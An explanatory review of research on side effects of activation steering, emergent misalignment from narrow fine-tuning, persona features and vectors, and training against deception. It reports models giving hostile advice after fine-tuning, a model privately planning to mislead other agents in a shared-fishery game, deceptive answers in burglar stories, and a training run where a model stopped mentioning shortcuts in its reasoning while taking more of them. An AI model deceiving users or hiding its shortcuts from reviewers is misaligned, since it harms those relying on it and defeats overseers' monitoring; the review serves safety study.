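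The usual way to anticipate side effects is to compare directions. The cosine between A and B is the same as the cosine between B and A, so it gives the same forecast for the effect of steering A on B and of steering B on A. When those effects have opposite signs, one forecast must be wrong. Any other symmetric measure of similarity has the same problem, which helps to explain why Ong and colleagues could account for at most 23% of the variation with such measures. The best measure also differed between models, so a developer would need to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

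A simplified example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Take a model with two behaviours, A and B, whose steering directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Between the layer where the researcher steers and the layer where the behaviours become readable, the network transforms the activations. Suppose that the transformation is a matrix W with rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.4, 1):

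steering A: W (1, 0) = (1, −0.4)

steering B: W (0, 1) = (0.5, 1)

The first number is the change in A and the second is the change in B. Steering A lowers B by 0.4, and steering B raises A by 0.5. From the cosine of 0, we would have expected no side effect either way. Side effects can therefore come from the layers in between as well as from superposition, the overlap between stored directions.

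Developers sometimes compare a new steering vector with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and take a low cosine similarity as a sign that the vector is safe. This similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecast applies the same idea to real models. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, with no steering, and recorded the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on. From these they fitted a propagation map, a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. For each behaviour they also trained a linear probe r, which estimates the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is:

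forecast = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

The map carries the steering direction vᵢ forward to the later layer, and the probe converts the result into a predicted change in behaviour j. The forecast for behaviour A's effect on behaviour B uses A's steering direction and B's probe, so it can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A. A developer can also forecast effects on behaviours that nobody can steer, because the affected behaviour needs only a probe.

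To test the method, the researchers held out one steered behaviour at a time and predicted its effects on the others. They scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the measured effects, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Method | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | Directions only | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
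| Cosine adjusted for uneven spread of activations | Directions and unsteered text | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour | Effects measured earlier | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The propagation forecast did better than the other methods that need no steering, but it is far from the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could reliably detect in ordinary text. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and simpler methods narrowly beat the forecast in both Gemma models.

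A developer may care most about whether a large side effect will be an increase or a decrease. Among the tenth of effects that the propagation forecast predicted to be largest, it got 68, 78 and 71% of the signs right in the three models, against 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The ordinary cosine is poor at ordering all the side effects, but an appendix reports that it got 66, 75 and 67% of the signs right among the effects it predicted to be largest. The differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

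The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the largest tenth of actual effects, though the predicted sign was right for at least 90% of those it included. An effect's size depends mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes, whichever behaviour the researcher steers. A list of the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast, but making one requires steering the model many times.

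Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations, accuracy clearly improved only in Gemma-3-12B. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlation for new steering directions to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

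These results depend on the judge model. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with it, but the human check was weak. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, and agreed closely enough with the judge on only four. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes many behaviours at once, but weaker evidence of what exactly changes when, say, the initiative score rises.

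### One vector, different inputs

Each entry in the matrix is an average over 96 prompts, and the effect can vary a lot between sets of prompts. Ong and colleagues subtracted this average from the effect on each set in Gemma-3-4B, and the remainders from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.28. Their measurements are therefore much more reliable for a vector's overall effect than for its effect on one kind of prompt, such as coding requests.

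Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors that worked on average often had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause by testing an older model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, on two-choice questions about 36 behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples pointed in a similar direction, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the steering vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not describe any of them well.

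Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. A behaviour may therefore have no single correct direction to compare, which is another reason to be careful with cosines.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of the examples and the success of steering across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be compatible with Braun's results, because the studies used different measures and tests. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the positive and negative examples, which can be large even if the examples are widely scattered, whereas Braun's measures take consistency into account. One study also tested open-ended answers, while the other tested a choice between two options. For now, developers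 can't rely on a quick calculation to predict whether a vector will work.

Changing the language can worsen the side effects even when the intended effect carries over. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. They tried to make the models' answers express up to 500 concepts, then repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows three of the methods on the smaller model, with scores from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a learned steering method that adjusts its strength for every token.

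| Method | Gain in the concept, English / other languages | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

The standard method, the difference of averages, had a third of the effect of prompting and did more damage. Both kinds of damage more than doubled outside English. A-PSR had a larger effect than prompting but made the answers much less relevant. Under Yang and colleagues' standard weighting of eleven side effects, no steering method beat prompting on the intended effect without causing worse side effects overall. However, they found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement.

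*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes one steering strength, as a company would have to before releasing a product, and then changes the conditions. Many effects that looked strong under the original conditions did not persist under the new ones.

### Side effects that an overall score hides

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a side effect that is easy to miss. Language models sometimes cave, giving up a right answer because the user objects. The researchers made a vector from the difference between cases where Qwen3-4B kept a right answer and cases where it caved. Steering with it reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced valid corrections, where the model gives up a wrong answer after an objection, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy stayed the same, so checking only caving and accuracy would not have revealed that steering had mostly made the model stick to its answers, right or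 wrong.

Removing the part of the vector that overlapped with the direction for wrong answers did not help, because steering still reduced both caving and correction. The method also did not transfer well to other models. It had a weak effect in Qwen3-8B and did no better than a random direction in OLMo-2 7B.

The side effects a researcher finds depend heavily on which tests they choose. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering for safety-related behaviours changed reasoning scores by less than 2% in every case, so a developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have found almost no side effects. Social behaviours and moral judgement changed most. Steering Llama-3.1-8B on one form of hallucination left it partly vulnerable to harmful requests, more explicitly biased and less moral, even when the researchers applied the vector only under certain conditions. Si and colleagues tested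 eight training-free methods on four models and found that changing a model's internals improved truthfulness and reduced bias more than changing its input did, but often made the model less useful.

### Behaviours that resist steering

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights while the models summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. They could control the summaries' topic, sentiment and reading level. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached about 2, and then the summaries often just repeated toxic words. This is probably because developers train these models to avoid toxic language. The resistance is welcome in this case, but it suggests that other behaviours strongly reinforced by training may also be hard to change by steering.

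In this study, steering a Qwen model with 32 billion weights towards toxicity also made the sentiment of its text more negative, but steering sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity. The researchers otherwise report few effects on properties they did not mean to change. However, they measured only four properties besides text quality, compared with 67 in Ong and colleagues' study.

Bas and Novak suggest that steering works better for dispositions than for knowledge. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting it to play the part. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. This makes sense, since a steering vector can make a model more outgoing without supplying facts about a person's life. But the pattern was not consistent within the study. When the researchers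 varied the steering strength, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest scores, above those for personality traits.

Larger models sometimes recover while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. Llama-3.3-70B successfully corrected itself in 3.8% of its steered answers, and the smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

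Part of this recovery is an ordinary reaction to off-topic text. An unsteered model given an off-topic beginning also corrected itself, and did so more often than the steered model. But when McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic beginning of the same length as a natural correction, its continuation improved less than half as much as it did after a natural correction, so the preceding text does not explain the whole recovery. They point out that this resistance to steering could protect a model from tampering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

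### Too strong a push

Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, the trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Averaged over all their trials, steered answers scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. The steered average includes strengths from 1 to 20, so it probably understates how coherent answers would be at a well-chosen strength.

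Coherence can decline steeply as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.5-27B that applied vectors at 16 layers at once. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5.

Braun and colleagues report that the model's summaries broke down in two stages as they increased the steering strength. The summaries first included made-up facts that fit the vector, such as happy events that weren't in the article when the vector was for positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. A developer is more likely to overlook the made-up facts, because the text still reads well and the sentiment score is still rising. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries broke down. Combining a moderate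 strength with a prompt gave the best balance of control and quality. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, a strength of 0.5 plus a prompt changed the sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone.

A common explanation for the breakdown is that a network uses only a small region of the space of possible activations. The later layers learn to process activations from that region during training, and strong steering produces activations unlike any they were trained on. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a mathematical model of steering that assumes activations become less usable the further they move from the region.

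### Steering along a curve

If the region is curved, a straight push will eventually leave it, even if it points towards the right place. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, propose following the curve instead. A manifold is a curve, a surface or its equivalent in more dimensions. In their main example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages lie roughly on a circle in the order of the week, with Sunday next to Monday.

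Suppose a researcher wants to move the answer gradually from Monday to Thursday. With h₀ and h₁ for the two averages and t running from 0 to 1, straight steering sets the activations to:

h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

On a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where the activations do not clearly represent any day. Manifold steering first fits a smooth curve s through the seven averages, and then moves along it from Monday's position u₀ to Thursday's position u₁:

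h(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Halfway along this path, the activations lie between those for Tuesday and Wednesday.

The model's answers fit this picture. On the curved path, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn, while on straight paths it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that straight steering could also make words other than days more likely. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each path strayed from the model's ordinary patterns of answers. Over four tasks, involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, curved paths stayed on average 2.8 times closer to those patterns than straight paths did.

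They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the answers change in the natural order, without using the curve's location in the search. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though the match was much better for weekdays than for ages. In another task, the model learned from its prompt how a set of words was arranged on a grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moved the answer across the grid but hardly up or down. Developers would like this kind of separate control over traits.

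The main obstacle is finding the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues already knew the order of the days and the layout of the grid, but nobody has a comparable map of generosity or honesty. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to learn the surface from activations without labels. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses another method of steering along curves to change behaviours in two small models, and finds that it helps most where the surface is strongly curved. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also examined only the next token, whereas traits show over whole answers and conversations.

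They suggest that straight steering has side effects because it ignores the curvature. That is plausible for the breakdown at high strengths, but less so for the side effects in Ong and colleagues' matrix, which appeared at strengths too low to make the text degenerate. A straight line also described most of those side effects well. If the network connects disclosing more uncertainty with being less thorough, steering along the curve would not prevent one from accompanying the other.

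## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's general character

A researcher who steers a model chooses the direction of the change, but a developer who fine-tunes one chooses only the examples, and training can change far more than the examples are about. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the best-known case by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. After they trained models to write insecure code, the models gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with human values or interests, and here it was "emergent" because nothing in the training examples showed it.

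### Insecure code and hostile answers

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with a programming task, such as writing a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with insecure code and no warning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the researchers wanted to know whether the resulting model could describe its own tendencies. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, rated its code 15 out of 100 for security and its own alignment 40. The researchers then tried harmless questions. The model suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

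After the extra training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure is the better estimate because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing the answers, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. With the same training, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for code.

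The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a control model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, so programming examples alone were not the cause. Another control was a "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than this model but did worse on several tests of misalignment, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

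In the most informative control, the users explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The assistant gave the same answers as in the main experiment, but the model did not become misaligned. The effect therefore depends on what an answer implies about the assistant, such as whether it is helping a teacher or harming a user who expects working code. A developer could not predict the effect from the answers alone.

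Before publishing their results, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible findings would be. The researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising.

### A small change to the weights is enough

Other researchers soon produced the effect with different data. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. All eight data sets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than cartoonishly wrong ones. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues got a similar effect by training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow area.

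Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, which makes it harder to dismiss the hostile answers as the output of a damaged network. They found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and they could produce it with a very small change. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only an added matrix ΔW of restricted form. In the smallest version, ΔW is the product of two vectors a and b, so for an input x to the edited matrix:

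ΔW x = (a·x) b

The edit adds a multiple of the same vector b for every input. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, as the last matrix of an MLP does, the edit amounts to steering along b with a strength that depends on the input. The direction is learned during training rather than chosen by the researcher.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the internal change. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

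The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

This suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious character, one of the many kinds whose text the model learned to continue in pretraining. Strengthening it makes the model more likely to give bad advice like that in the fine-tuning examples, but also to behave badly elsewhere. This explanation fits the teaching control, since a well-meaning assistant would also write flawed code for a class.

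Studies of other models support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering aligned models with a single feature made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions before any fine-tuning, which is better evidence that they cause misalignment than finding them in an already misaligned model.

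*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining on more text about well-behaved AI did not protect models from harmful fine-tuning, although some protection would be plausible if the characters come from pretraining. The extra text improved behaviour at first, but all four models, whatever their pretraining, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful data sets.

Wang and colleagues also found that the effect was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level.

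The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while tests still found 0% misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. However, Wang and colleagues already knew which trait to look for, and an unknown side effect would be harder to detect this way.

### Why training finds the general change

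The persona account explains how a broad change could fit narrow examples, but not why training would produce a broad change rather than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Training reduces the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the desired answers a higher probability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises their result: the generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss, even on the narrow task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes the broad solution as more stable.

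The training examples also do not penalize a broad change. A data set of bad medical advice contains no questions about money or boredom, so the loss is the same whether the model's answers to those questions stay good or turn bad. Unless the developer adds examples or penalties that cover other topics, the outcome depends on which solution training reaches most easily.

### A forecast from distance

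Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, and that one can forecast where it will be strongest. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations h for a test prompt and the average activations μ for the training prompts. The distance between them is:

distance = 1 − cosine(h, μ)

They then fine-tuned the models and had another model rate the answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce worse answers. In models without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

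The distance is predictive, but less accurate for a single prompt than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the layer that worked best. The distance also failed to predict the effect of small wording changes. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could move the evilness score by more than 50 points out of 100.

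The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In OLMo, an open model with 32 billion weights, the misalignment directions from the medical and financial data sets had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the medical and insecure-code directions. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Ablating the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%, so a developer who used it on the assumption that misalignment has one general direction would have made the model worse.

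Li and colleagues also reject the idea of an evil persona, because models they merely prompted to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and evilness. This result is evidence against a complete switch of character. It is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' version, in which several features rise by different amounts, because a persona feature could itself be more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

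Other results suggest that "evil" is too simple a description. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six harmful data sets. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, as GPT-4o had, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 data sets on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly on the individual behaviours, so a developer cannot tell from a single score what has changed.

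### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They called a model emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs.

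This seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' results in tiny models, but those models were trained on bad advice, which generally causes more misalignment than the insecure code Schreiber and Goldstein used. Schreiber and Goldstein also asked models to complete neutral sentences instead of answering questions. Their results are good evidence that insecure code does not reliably change a model's character, but they do not rule out that other data could misalign small models.

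Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they tested, had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* is less encouraging. It tested 29 schedules for the size of the training steps, on one model and one data set, and none improved general alignment while keeping the training loss as low. The two results may be compatible, because a model's success at a task can level off while the loss continues to fall. In that case, a model whose training is stopped early fits the examples less closely but is nearly as good at the task.

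It is also in doubt whether good examples can easily reverse the misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and later risky training hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again. This does not refute Wang and colleagues' result with secure code, which used a different model and different data, but developers should rule out the effect of answer length before concluding that good examples have restored good behaviour.

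Models can also pass standard evaluations without fully recovering. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which models passed them after a supposed remedy but became misaligned again when the prompt contained certain cues.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite effect. They began with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and more than 90% of its answers on their safety tests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model had written the safe answers by following one of four sets of principles, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or obedience to humans.

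Every narrowly trained model became safer in general, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Even the least successful model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

A general habit of refusing may explain part of this. The safety test consists of harmful requests, so a model that learned to decline anything suspicious would do well on it without becoming kinder or more honest. But that habit would not explain why models trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with duty-based ones, or why models trained on duty-based answers did the reverse. None of the training examples asked about ethical theory. The models trained for obedience showed their intended outlook less clearly.

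Narrow training can therefore spread good behaviour as well as bad, but how far it spreads depends on details that are hard to judge in advance. The virtue-based model was the safest of those trained on all kinds of safety examples, while the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained only on harassment examples.

### Descriptions of users that change trust

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on descriptions of the people who use AI, rather than on examples of an assistant behaving well or badly, as in the experiments above. They generated four sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles, research papers and forum threads, all based on the same 1,625 realistic uses of a chatbot. The sets differed only in the users' main motive. In the prosocial set users wanted to help others, in the antisocial set they wanted to exploit them, in the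 third they pursued legitimate personal goals, and in the fourth they just wanted to finish the task. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

They then had the models play the investor in the Trust Game, with $10 to send. The table shows how much the models sent after seeing a record of the other player's last ten exchanges. The random device sets the amount returned, with no human choice involved.

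| Other player and record | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI user, generous record | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

Antisocial training made the model distrust people, especially the AI users described in the documents. It did not make the model keep its money in general, since the model sent more than the prosocial model did to a device with a bad record. The antisocial model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Prosocial models also gave AI users more than antisocial models did in a Dictator Game, where no money can come back, but the antisocial results varied a lot between training runs.

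The effects were less predictable when measured against the original model. Both versions of Qwen sent more than the original to a stranger with no record, even the antisocial version, which was trained to expect exploitation. In OLMo, the amounts fell in the expected order, with the prosocial version sending $3.40, the original $2.30 and the antisocial version $1.10. The difference between the two kinds of training therefore carried over to a second model, but antisocial training raised the amount sent in Qwen and lowered it in OLMo.

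Prosocial training did not make groups cooperate better either. Kumar and colleagues simulated a lake with 100 tons of fish, shared by five copies of a model. Each month, the copies chose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to 100 tons. Groups of the original Qwen kept the fishery going for 12 months in all five runs. Groups of prosocial models did so in only 6 of 15 runs, and antisocial groups in none. A single antisocial model ruined all 15 groups in which the other four were originals. Its private notes included plans to mislead the others, such as slightly exceeding an agreed limit and calling it an accident. All the models in this test had extra training to reduce formatting errors, but some errors remained, so some of the prosocial groups' failures may have had little to do with cooperation.

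Kumar and colleagues also tested whether emotion could explain the difference in trust. The activations of the prosocial and antisocial models differed along directions for negative emotions, but steering along a combination of these directions by up to four times the measured difference changed the amounts sent by at most $0.13. Stronger steering had larger effects. The activations also differed along a direction for personas, which runs from roles like caregiver to roles like saboteur, but steering along it changed the amounts by at most $0.09. These directions therefore account for little of the difference in behaviour, unlike the toxic persona feature, which could switch misalignment on and off.

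### Training a model to treat others like itself

Another approach is to choose the internal change first and train the network to make it. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, using an idea from neuroscience. When people empathise with someone, their brain activity partly resembles the activity for their own experiences, and unusually altruistic people show more of this overlap. The researchers reasoned that a model might deceive others less if it processed information about them more like information about itself.

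They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal the item, and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Fine-tuning then reduced the mean squared difference between the activations for the two prompts at one attention layer:

loss = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

The main test was a related story in which the model plays a character who wants to steal a valuable object and knows which of two rooms holds it. Bob, a burglar, asks where it is, and recommending the wrong room counts as deception. Two further stories, Escape Room and Treasure Hunt, tested whether the effect carried over. The table gives the share of deceptive answers before and after training, along with scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability marked out of 10.

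| Test | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Escape Room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure Hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

These changes are large, and asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The two larger models lost some general ability, and the smallest remained almost completely deceptive in the Treasure Hunt.

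It is less clear that the models became more honest. A model asked which room it would recommend to itself would naturally name the one with the valuable object. Training it to process a question about Bob in the same way could teach it to name that room whoever asks. This would count as honesty in all three stories, because the truthful answer in each is also the one the model would give itself. A better test would include other kinds of lies, such as flattering a user or hiding a mistake.

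Carauleanu and colleagues did check that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, the models identified where Bob would think it was with 95 to 100% accuracy. This rules out the models completely confusing themselves with Bob, but it doesn't rule out that they simply learned to name the valuable room.

The internal evidence is mixed too. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other activations in the MLP layers stayed at 0.527, even though deception fell by more than 90 points. The researchers then measured the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.7. Since they chose this measure after the first showed no change, it is weak evidence that self-other overlap caused the drop in deception.

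### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

In a training run at Google, a score improved but the trait it was supposed to reflect did not. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes how the company penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty also accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it still took them.

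Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it had become much more honest about its work. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

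## Predicting and removing character traits with persona vectors and weight arithmetic

Developers usually discover that fine-tuning has changed a model's character only by testing it afterwards. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes a method for predicting and preventing such changes. The method uses persona vectors, which are the same kind of steering direction that Sun and Zhang used for altruism. A program computes each vector from a written description of the trait. The researchers studied mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

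### From a description to a direction

The researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short definition. A language model uses these to write opposing instructions, such as to be evil and to be harmless, and questions that should bring out the difference, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona.

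Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the program discards answers that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The program then takes the usual difference of averages at each layer, using all the tokens of each remaining answer. The researcher keeps the layer where steering changes the trait most. Later studies use layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B.

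Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. Anthropic also found that a vector's reading just before an answer begins predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes an interface that uses such readings to preview a custom chatbot's character from its instructions. Without the interface, people overestimated their chatbots' good traits and underestimated harmful ones such as sycophancy.

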